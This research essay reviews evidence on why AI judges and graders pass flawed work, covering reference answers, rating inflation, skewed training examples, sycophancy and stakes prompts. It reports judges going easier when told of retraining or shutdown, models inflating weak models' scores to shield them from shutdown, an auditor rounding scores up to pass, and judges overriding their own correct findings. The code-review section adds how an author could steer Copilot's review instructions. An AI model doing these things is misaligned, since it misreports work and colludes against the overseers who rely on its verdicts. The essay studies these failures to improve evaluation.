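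False accepts depended more on which model had written the answer. Strong models' mistakes were harder to catch, perhaps because the rest of their solutions were sound. A judge's own problem-solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, better solvers were not noticeably better judges.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) uses this connection by having the judge answer the question first and treat its own answer as the reference. Judges then caught many more wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. They did worse on questions they had got wrong, because they penalised correct answers for differing from their own.

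Supplying a correct reference may not avoid this problem, because judges don't always follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports a test in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told judges to grade by the reference, but the judges often relied on what they already believed. They were right about the facts in this test, but the same habit would do harm if a judge held a false belief and the reference was correct. References do still affect grading. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that a correct solution made the marking of structured physics questions more accurate and a false one made it less accurate.

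A model that can solve a problem can still misgrade answers to it. Current models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, yet in *RealMath-Eval* Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of 224 real student exam answers. It differed by that much on only 12.8% of AI-written answers to the same problems. When a second person marked 50 of the student answers, none of the scores differed by two points or more. The researchers suggest that students make more varied and less predictable mistakes than models do.

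### Serious faults and passing scores

The judge gave some of those scores even though it had found and described the fault. One student simplified a trigonometric function wrongly and then used the wrong function for the rest of the question. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 out of 14, while the expert had given it 2. Gemini had awarded credit for later steps that would have been valid if the simplification had been right, which the marking scheme did not allow for this mistake.

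Another student checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general result, and then left a term out of a sum. Gemini 3 Pro noted both problems but gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5.

The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often a judge names a serious fault and then excuses it. A broader count covers the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro and the expert differed by two points or more. In 26 of them, they mainly disagreed about how heavily to penalise an error. Another 20 involved gaps in logic that the judge treated too leniently or overlooked, and 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. A judge can therefore be good at finding errors and still need clearer instructions about how heavily to penalise them.

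AI reviewers of research papers can also criticize a paper without failing it. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers built on o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance.

When an AI judge and a human examiner disagree about how serious a fault is, it isn't always clear that the AI is wrong. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it between 5.5 and 6 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro mentioned the missing citation. One human examiner gave the answer 1 point because of the omission. The other two gave it 7 and 8, and one of them wrote that the section was implicit in the reasoning.

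## Lenient human raters and lopsided examples

One common explanation for AI graders' leniency is that they learned it from people, either from lenient ratings in their training text or from sets of examples with too few failures. People do rate generously, but it is much harder to show that AI graders learned this from them.

### Why people avoid low ratings

Rilke and Sliwka collected published figures on how companies rate their employees on five-point scales, including a survey of 63 large American firms. Managers very rarely use the two lowest grades. The most common grade is the middle one or the one above it, and many more employees are rated above the middle than below it.

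Some of this praise may be deserved, since firms try to hire capable people and dismiss those who do badly. To separate deserved praise from leniency, researchers need to know how well people performed. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, measured performance directly in an online experiment where 780 workers each typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images. Other participants, acting as supervisors, each saw a stranger's results on a sample of the images and estimated that worker's overall score out of 100.

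When the worker's pay didn't depend on the rating, supervisors gave an average rating of 43.2, almost the same as the workers' average score of 42.6. Other supervisors knew that each rating point earned the worker two cents. The researchers, not the supervisors, paid this bonus. These supervisors' ratings averaged 51.5, although their workers had done no better.

Kusterer and Sliwka describe the supervisor's choice with a model from economics, which predicts that

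rating = best estimate of performance + (concern for the worker × value of a rating point to the worker) ÷ cost of inaccuracy.

The worker gains the same amount from every extra point, but the supervisor's loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the error. The supervisor therefore loses almost nothing from the first few points of exaggeration, and stops when the next point would add more loss than benefit.

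The model predicts that a bonus will raise the ratings of weak and strong workers by the same amount, which is roughly what happened. It also predicts that paying supervisors for accuracy will make them less lenient, and such payments removed about two-thirds of the extra leniency. Contrary to the model's prediction, the most generous supervisors, judged by how they shared money with strangers, did not respond more strongly to the bonus. They spent longer on the task than other supervisors and made smaller errors.

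Bonuses also made the ratings less informative. When supervisors had no reward for accuracy, their ratings explained 18% of the variation in true performance without a bonus and 7.5% with one. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every rating would not repair this.

A low rating can also leave the rater worse off. Kusterer and Sliwka later showed the workers their true scores and ratings, then let them share money with their supervisors. Workers whose ratings were too low gave up 23 cents on average, which brought the supervisor 42 cents. Those whose ratings were too high gave up 33 cents, which brought the supervisor 59. Workers responded this way even when the rating had not affected their pay.

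Raters who know the people they rate have more reason to avoid conflict. *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) compared supervisors' ratings at a call centre with more objective measures of performance. The ratings were more inflated in smaller teams, and there was some evidence that supervisors favoured employees they had rated before.

Ratings in online marketplaces can also become more lenient and more compressed when it is unclear who is to blame for poor quality, according to experiments by Rice and by Bolton and colleagues that Kusterer and Sliwka cite. But uncertainty doesn't always produce leniency. In Kusterer and Sliwka's own experiment, supervisors who saw four pages of a worker's results instead of one spread their ratings out more, but their average rating barely changed.

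### Did AI graders copy people?

An AI grader has no obvious reason to spare a worker's feelings or fear revenge. When Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information as the human supervisors, its ratings did not rise when a bonus was at stake. If models have learned leniency from human writing in their training data, as Rilke and Sliwka suggest, they probably learned it from the ratings and the polite language around them, without learning the raters' motives.

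However, the resemblance between human and AI ratings is only a correlation. Vague scales and limited evidence could make people and models rate alike even if neither had learned from the other. GPT-5-mini was not lenient towards data-entry workers when the standard was clear, so any learned leniency matters most when the standard is unclear.

AI graders can be lenient even about work that people rate strictly, which suggests they don't simply copy people. Human reviewers often give low ratings to papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. *OpenReviewer* (Idahl and Ahmadi, 2024) compared human and AI ratings of 400 such papers on a scale from 1 to 10. The human average was 5.4, while four general-purpose models averaged between 6.9 (Llama-3.1-70B) and 8.1 (Llama-3.1-8B), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in between.

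In two other comparisons, the gap was widest for weak papers. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, including papers that human reviewers would have rejected. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers and found that it overrated the weaker ones but was closer to human reviewers on the stronger ones.

Newer models can be as strict as people. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human median ratings in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study, and most AI judges of school essays were harsher than the human raters. AI graders therefore don't just reproduce the typical human rating for each kind of work. These comparisons can't rule out that the graders learned a general preference for positive judgements from their training text.

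A direct test requires changing the training data and checking whether the ratings change too. Idahl and Ahmadi came close by training Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the highest ratings on average of their four models, on about 79,000 human reviews from the same two conferences. Its average rating fell from 8.1 to 5.4, the same as the human average. Its average distance from the human reviewers' mean rating of each paper fell from 2.95 points to 0.96.

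Much of this improvement could come from the lower average alone. If the human ratings follow a bell curve with the reported spread of 1.2 points, a reviewer that gave every paper a 5.4 would also be about 0.96 points off on average. The training lowered the model's ratings, but the smaller error doesn't show that the model became better at telling weak papers from strong ones.

This experiment also doesn't show where the original leniency came from. Training on reviews also taught the model the conferences' standards and the format of a review. To isolate the effect of lenient ratings, researchers would have to train the same model on two sets of reviews that differed only in their severity.

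### Too few failures to learn from

A grader's training examples can be lopsided even if every label is accurate. Agrawal and colleagues report that in PRM800K, a widely used set of mathematics solutions with a label on each step, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A ten-step solution with one mistake fails as a whole but supplies nine examples of good work and one of bad. *Athena* (2025) describes two other sets of labelled steps, in which 19% and 21% of the steps are bad.

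Bad examples also take a long time to collect. The experts who labelled programming feedback for Jain and colleagues marked only about 7.5% of it invalid. Finding 1,000 invalid pieces would therefore mean labelling about 13,000, which would take nearly 1,500 hours at those experts' pace.

If g is the share of good examples in a grader's training data, the earlier formula for the best criterion, c = ln(g ÷ (1 − g)) ÷ d′, shows how a lopsided mix could make the grader lenient. Qwen-PRM-7B, one of the lenient step graders described earlier, has a d′ of about 1.2. If 73.1% of its training steps were good, its best c would be 0.85, and it would pass 92% of right steps and fail 40% of wrong ones. With equal numbers of good and bad steps, c would be zero, and the grader would judge 72% of each kind correctly.

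The model's actual figures are 95% and 31%, so an imbalance of this size could explain most of its leniency. This is only a rough check, because the model's training data may have had a different mix.

Tests with different training data support the explanation less. When Agrawal and colleagues gave Qwen-PRM-7B extra bad steps but trained it in the ordinary way, which treats each step separately, its true negative rate (TNR) rose by only 3 percentage points. Training it on the difference between right and wrong steps raised TNR by 8 points with just 12,000 examples, and their full method raised it by 22 points. The training method therefore seems to have mattered more than the extra bad steps.

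However, the added steps may have been poor examples of failure. Many were taken from later in the same solution and counted as wrong because they came too early, even if the mathematics was right. A grader trained on these could learn to notice misplaced steps without getting better at finding false ones.

*Athena* reports a simpler test, in which the training data repeated the solutions that contained errors. Using them either twice or five times raised the accuracy of best-of-eight selection on a set of visual mathematics problems from 74.8% to 75.2%, and using them ten times gave 74.9%. But choosing the best of eight answers depends on how the grader ranks them, so this test could easily miss a change in the pass mark.

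Some developers balance the data from the start. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write five answers to each of 20,000 instructions, including deliberately poor ones. Each answer was meant to deserve a different score from 1 to 5 and came with feedback explaining the score. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter grader on all 100,000 answers, with equal numbers at each score so that it wouldn't learn to favour certain scores. Their main results compare Prometheus with other graders, so they don't show how much the balancing helped.

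Equal numbers aren't always the right choice. A grader trained on them may learn to give failing verdicts about as often as passing ones, which could make it too strict when nearly all the work it receives is good. Deliberately bad answers from GPT-4 may also have more obvious faults than the failures a grader has to catch in use.

### Examples in the prompt

A prompt often includes a few graded examples to show the judge what to do. These examples are much easier to vary than training data, and they provide the clearest evidence that a lopsided set can cause leniency. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had an AI model answer questions about short videos. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer with the correct one and replied "yes" or "no". The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt.

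Two people also judged 200 answers from each of two datasets, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. The resulting human reference had an acceptance rate of 56.5% on the first dataset, NExT-QA. The table gives the judge's results in percent, with the TPR and TNR calculated from the error counts.

| Examples marked "yes" | Answers passed | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0 | 73 | 62 |
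| 2 of 4 (set A) | 55.5 | 63 | 54 |
| 2 of 4 (set B) | 55.0 | 68 | 62 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0 | 94 | 24 |

With three "yes" examples, the judge passed 86.0% of the same answers and wrongly accepted 66 of them, up from between 33 and 40. On the other dataset, MSVD-QA, it passed 83.0%, compared with 63.5% in the human reference. Three "no" examples did not make it unusually strict on either dataset.

The examples changed the judge's pass mark but did little to improve its ability to tell good answers from bad. On NExT-QA, its criterion (c) was between 0.1 and 0.2 with the first three sets and a much more lenient 1.1 with the last. Its sensitivity (d′) was low with all four sets, between 0.4 and 0.9.

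Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to answer "yes", so the "yes" examples strengthened that tendency while the "no" examples only offset it. That fits poorly with the results from the balanced sets, where the judge passed slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the human reference did. The researchers did not record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which they could have used to test their explanation.

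The experiment was also limited to one small judge and only one set with mostly "yes" examples. That set had two questions about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had the reverse. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that this difference explains the jump, because accuracy differed by only about nine points between question types in another part of their study.

They also tried prompts with a single example. Acceptance was 5 to 7 points higher on average with a "yes" example than with a "no" example. But swapping one example for another could change acceptance by as much as 18 points, so this comparison of a few examples is weak support. The researchers did not test sets with more than three-quarters "no" examples, which might still make the judge strict.

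The finding matters in practice because people usually choose good answers as examples, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Balancing the examples can remove this source of leniency, but their judge still passed between 38% and 48% of the bad answers with balanced sets.

### Earlier scores and repairs

A judge's prompt may also contain the results of an earlier round of grading. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier failing score, which the researchers had picked at random.

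Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores, by amounts ranging from less than 0.1 to 0.7 points. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 with GPT-4.1. The texts hadn't changed, so a record of failure can make a judge stricter for no good reason.

The size of the earlier score did not always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27 points. Every earlier score was a fail, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high earlier score would make a judge lenient.

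A grader that sees an earlier verdict can also repeat its mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to classify 222 marketing messages that another model had classified wrongly under a company's content rules. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it judged the messages from scratch, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. A second grader could therefore be less likely to catch a wrong pass if it sees the first grader's verdict.

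Earlier exchanges in a conversation can also make a judge more lenient. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check correct solutions to mathematics problems. Before some checks, the conversation included an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. After such an exchange, the models wrongly reported errors 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points less often than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. This happened with all three models and all five wordings of the instructions.

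One model reported even fewer errors when the earlier exchange had found a real mistake, the opposite of what we would expect if it were copying the previous verdict. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, the criterion became more lenient, with no detectable change in sensitivity. This was useful for these models, which had been reporting errors in 19% to 69% of the correct solutions. But if sensitivity stays the same, a judge that raises fewer false alarms will also miss more real errors.

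## Politeness training and knowledge of the consequences

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and people often approve of answers that agree with or praise them. A model can therefore learn sycophancy, a tendency to give answers that please the user. If this tendency carries over to grading, the model may pass work despite detecting its faults.

### From approval to leniency

Much of the research on sycophancy goes back to a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found it widespread in commercial assistants. The study also found that people, and the reward models that learn from their choices, often prefer well-written sycophantic answers, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues note in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). Earlier research summarised in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that assistants give more favourable feedback when users say that the work is their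 own. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally, which gives developers a reason to keep assistants sycophantic.

People's recorded choices favor agreeable answers less than this suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to rate how agreeable the answers were in three public datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of an open website, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

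Some of that agreement was deserved, because users are often right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Human raters can therefore reward undeserved agreement, but how much they do so depends on who they are and what they are judging.

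AI judges can add to the pressure when they supply the training rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed with users inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than versions trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

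Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. A grader that knows whose work it is marking might be more lenient for the same reason. But a grader marking an anonymous proof has no author in the conversation to please, so the effect may not carry over.

### Before and after training

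Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text (pre-training), then on example conversations (fine-tuning), and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (preference training). In one test, users describe their beliefs and ask the model which side of an argument it supports. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the user's view, where 50% would be neutral.

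| Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

The other two tests measured whether models abandon correct answers under pressure and whether they validate users who ask for personal advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's late jump in the table came from a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check.

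This doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. Larger models wrote many of the example conversations, and those models had gone through preference training. The three models are also much smaller than the ones people usually choose as judges.

None of these tests involves grading. A direct test would have the same model grade the same good and bad work before and after approval training, or with its sycophancy increased and decreased. If politeness makes graders lenient, the criterion (c) should rise while sensitivity (d′) stays about the same. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test.

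Methods for such a test already exist. Yang and colleagues found a pattern in each model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy, and strengthening it raised SmolLM3's sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes similar experiments on opinion questions with two larger models. Retraining can also increase sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that this training also made models more sycophantic, although *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy itself is to blame. Researchers could have models altered in these ways grade a set of good and bad work.

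The nearest published comparison comes from fact-checking. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested how six model families judged claims in social-media posts before and after post-training (all the stages after pre-training). Every family became better at telling true claims from false ones. The poster's job affected verdicts by less than one percentage point. Before post-training, OLMo-2 32B was slightly more likely to judge a claim true if the poster had a lower-status job, and this leniency disappeared at the fine-tuning stage. Post-training can remove a small leniency, but the study doesn't isolate approval training or measure how the overall pass mark moved.

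Without a direct test, verdicts that have other causes may be wrongly blamed on politeness. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an AI auditor that checked 23 packages of research material. In 17 of them, it rounded its average score up just enough to clear the acceptance mark. It also identified one type of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the score as far as the rubric required. Either reluctance to give bad news or careless use of the scoring rules would produce this behavior. The small Qwen model that answered "yes" to every logic problem already leaned toward "yes" before its instruction training.

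### Telling the judge what is at stake

A judge might also become lenient because it knows the consequences of a failing verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Over Content* with 1,520 fixed responses, including safe answers, borderline answers with subtly harmful content, refusals and openly harmful answers. Three open-weight judges labelled each response safe or unsafe, once with an ordinary prompt and once with each of three short statements added: that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that they would be permanently shut down, or that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

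The table gives the percentage of borderline answers that the judges flagged as unsafe on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard.

| Judge and benchmark | Ordinary prompt | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
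| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

After the promise of deployment, DeepSeek-R1-32B's figure on HarmBench dropped from 33.1% to 23.3%, the largest shift on these benchmarks. The threat of shutdown lowered the same judge's figure by only 2.3 points.

On HarmBench, the retraining warning may appear to have only shifted Qwen2.5-72B's pass mark. With the ordinary prompt, the model passed 90.0% of the safe answers and failed 38.7% of the borderline ones. With the warning, it passed 92.7% and failed 32.7%. If we count the borderline answers as bad work, its sensitivity (d′) stays at 1.0 while its criterion (c) rises from 0.78 to 0.95. The warning made it miss more harmful content but wrongly flag fewer safe answers.

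The overall evidence is weaker than the paper's count suggests. Gupta and colleagues made 72 comparisons on the two safety benchmarks and counted 58 as lenient, including those in which nothing changed. In their detailed tables, the share of flagged responses fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16.

The significance test also treats the 72 comparisons as independent, but each ordinary-prompt result serves as the baseline for three of them. If a judge happened to flag unusually many responses with the ordinary prompt, all three additions would seem to make it more lenient. Averaging the three leaves 24 comparisons, each with its own baseline. On HarmBench, 11 of the 12 moved towards leniency and one didn't change. On WildGuard, six moved towards leniency, five moved towards strictness and one didn't change. The average drop in flagged responses was 2.7 points on HarmBench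 and 0.5 on WildGuard.

The 72 comparisons leave out MT-Bench, a set of general questions on which the judges sometimes became stricter. With the shutdown warning, DeepSeek-V3 flagged 66.3% of refusals as unsafe, up from 55.0%, although it flagged fewer flawed answers. The experiment also had no control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the shifts could come from the longer prompt or, in the shutdown version, from calling the task a safety audit.

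Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, because a dangerous model could then harm millions of people. They suggest that training on human preferences has made models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high, but they did not test this by varying the judges' training. A simpler possibility is that the judges favour the model they are grading, which would benefit from a high score in all three cases. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models sometimes act to protect other models, and Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that this included inflating weak models' scores to save them from shutdown.

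DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these written explanations for words related to the consequences and found none. If that is right, reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal that knowledge of the consequences had influenced its verdict. But the search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of zero may mean that the search didn't work.

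### When a worker's bonus depends on the rating

Some AI judges ignore the consequences of their ratings. GPT-5-mini did not rate data-entry workers more generously when a bonus was at stake. In that test, Rilke and Sliwka showed the model how many of ten images a worker had transcribed correctly and asked for a rating that reflected the worker's percentage correct across all 100 images. For half of the ratings, they also told the model that the worker would receive $1 plus $2 × (rating ÷ 100), so ten extra points would earn the worker 20 cents.

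For a worker who got three of the ten images right, the fitted results give a GPT-5-mini rating of about 36 with or without the bonus, while human supervisors' ratings rose from about 35 to 45 when there was a bonus. Across all workers, the bonus changed the model's average rating by less than 0.1 points.

GPT-5-mini had little opportunity to rate generously because it was converting one number into another. The number of correct images explained more than 99% of the variation in its ratings, compared with about 27% for people after accounting for the bonus. In the stakes experiment, by contrast, the borderline answers on HarmBench shifted most. Consequences may therefore matter more when the evidence is open to interpretation.

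The two experiments also differ in their judges, the kind of work, and whether a person or an AI model stands to gain. Adding a bonus to Rilke and Sliwka's job applications, which GPT-5-mini already rated too generously, would better test whether unclear evidence makes the difference.

### Hints of failure and success

Sycophancy can make a judge harsher as well as more lenient. A judge that defers to the people who wrote its prompt may fail good work when they seem to expect failure.

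Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check an AI agent's work. After each judge gave a verdict, the researchers ran it again with a false note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that the note reversed.

| Tasks | Good work failed after a hint of failure | Bad work passed after a hint of success |
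|---|---|---|
| Databases (AJ-Bench Postgres) | 61 | 34 |
| Files (AJ-Bench Filesystem) | 50 | 18 |
| Web research (AJ-Bench Deep Search) | 53 | 14 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 28 | 5 |
| Software fixes (SWE-Bench Verified) | 21 | 36 |

On four of the five datasets, hints of failure reversed more correct verdicts than hints of success did. The exception used SWE-Bench tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest that the judges may have seen these tasks in training, and that the passing tests in the agents' records made it harder to get the judges to fail good work. Without that dataset, all four judges were easier to push from pass to fail than from fail to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 reversed 55% of its correct passes and 24% of its correct fails, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 29% and 12%.

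Part of this difference may come from how strict the judges already were. A strict judge passes some good work only narrowly, so a small push is enough to make it fail that work. Either way, these results are hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to give failing verdicts.

In 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records into a database as required, but failed the run because the supposed expert had failed it.

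The note's wording and position also mattered. The confident expert note reversed 31% of correct verdicts, averaged across judges and datasets. A hesitant remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work reversed 11%. Notes in the agent's record had roughly half as much effect as notes in the judge's instructions. An agent's claim of success may therefore sway a judge less than the same claim from the person requesting the grade.

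### How much these causes can explain

Knowledge of the consequences can explain very little of the leniency in ordinary tests, because researchers don't usually tell judges what will happen to the person or model they are grading. When Gupta and colleagues did tell them, the average effect was less than three points even on HarmBench. The retraining warning raised Qwen2.5-72B's criterion by 0.17, while the criteria of Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B differed by almost 1.0 on computer-use runs without a warning.

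Approval training could have a larger effect, but it doesn't reliably produce lenient judges. Developers commonly train chatbots this way, yet nearly all the essay judges that Sunkavalli tested were harsher than the human markers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that, on answers nearly all their judges agreed about, all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false accepts, while none of the errors by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra or gpt-oss-120b were. Differences in approval training might explain some of this variation, but so might differences in ability.

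Politeness also can't explain why a grader misses a fault, unless it makes the grader check less carefully. Only about a quarter of Qwen3-VL-235B's false accepts on computer-use runs seemed to come from a lenient pass mark, and politeness may not be the reason for that leniency. Approval training could matter more when a grader identifies a serious fault but passes the work anyway, though nobody has measured how many of those passes the training causes.

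## AI code review and the missing "request changes"

An AI code reviewer can find a serious fault, describe it accurately and still give no failing verdict, because the product around the model may not allow one. Human reviewers on GitHub can comment, approve or request changes, and only "request changes" is a failing verdict. In a repository that requires reviews, a request for changes also blocks the merge until the reviewer approves or someone dismisses the request, while a comment doesn't block it by default.

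### What Copilot can decide

By default, Copilot only comments. It labels each comment as high, medium or low severity, but even a high-severity comment doesn't fail the change. Administrators can let it approve changes, but as of late September 2026, GitHub's instructions describe no setting that lets it request changes.

Copilot can give a written verdict that a change is not ready to approve, but only a positive assessment can count towards a merge.

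| Copilot's assessment | Approvals off (the default) | Approvals on |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | No effect on merging | Counts as an approval |
| Not ready | No effect on merging | No approval, but a person can supply one |

Letting Copilot approve changes can therefore let more bad ones through. Suppose a team requires one approval, and its human reviewer and Copilot make errors independently. The human passes 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, while Copilot passes 90% of good changes and 40% of bad ones (these rates are made up). If a change's author turns to the human whenever Copilot withholds approval, the change merges when either reviewer passes it. If Copilot could block changes, both would have to pass the change.

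| Rule | Good changes merged | Bad changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 90% | 20% |
| Human or Copilot | 99% | 52% |
| Human and Copilot | 81% | 8% |

A team that requires two approvals gets a result closer to the last row, unless a second person approves instead of Copilot. An organisation can also avoid the risk by keeping the feature off in all its repositories. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if the author later adds new code, just as it would cancel a person's.

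Authors can also influence how Copilot reviews their pull requests, because Copilot reads a repository's custom review instructions from the branch under review. GitHub presents this as a way to test new instructions before merging them. But an author could use it to tell Copilot to ignore certain problems, and a coding agent that edits the instruction files could weaken the review by accident. Administrators could reduce this risk by not letting Copilot approve changes to them.

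### What other AI reviewers do

Other automated reviewers also tend to leave only comments. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 pull requests that each had at least one comment on the code, drawn from a public collection of AI-written code changes. Automated reviewers wrote all the comments in 281 pull requests, none of which had an approval or a request for changes. Of the other 2,828, which had at least one human reviewer, 492 (17.4%) were classified as "changes requested".

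The absence of change requests in the 281 pull requests is unlikely to be due to chance. If automated reviewers requested changes on just 2% of pull requests, a set of that size would contain no such requests only about 0.3% of the time.

Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that these tools can't approve or request changes on their own, but their data show only that the tools didn't. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) describes CodeRabbit, Sourcery and PR-Agent as posting review decisions as well as comments, so for some products the missing verdict may depend on the tool's settings. Chowdhury and Ferdous's data also exclude pull requests with no comments on the code, so they would miss cases where a tool found nothing wrong and approved without commenting.

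### How often people request changes

Human reviewers at companies requested changes on about one in eight pull requests before coding agents arrived and about one in four afterwards, which makes the lack of failing verdicts from AI reviewers more notable.

In the Harvard working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and used differences in when they adopted coding agents to estimate the agents' effects. After adoption, the share of pull requests with changes requested rose by 12 percentage points from a baseline of 13%, according to the paper's figures as reported in Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). The size of pull requests did not change significantly.

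The agents may have written worse code, or the firms may have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-written code after such code caused outages.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data from 655 firms up to August 2026. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), the new version estimates that active review took 58.5% longer after firms adopted agents and that comments per change rose by 38.6%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. This suggests that reviewers were catching many of the faults in the extra code, although bug reports don't capture everything they missed.

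Humans still did most of this reviewing. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports that about 80% of the firms in the earlier version had used AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3% of the review comments.

Requests for changes seem to be rarer in public repositories. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) found them in about 4% of 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 repositories. The sample leaves out changes that authors abandoned after a reviewer objected, so the rate for all pull requests could be higher. Reviewsaur sells a tool meant to make reviewers read more carefully, so it has a reason to emphasise lax reviewing.

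Human reviewers often approve code with no sign of scrutiny. In the same sample, 62% of approvals had no written comment, and about a third of the pull requests in team repositories merged without anyone's approval. Reviewsaur acknowledges that some of the reviewers who left no comment may have discussed the code elsewhere.

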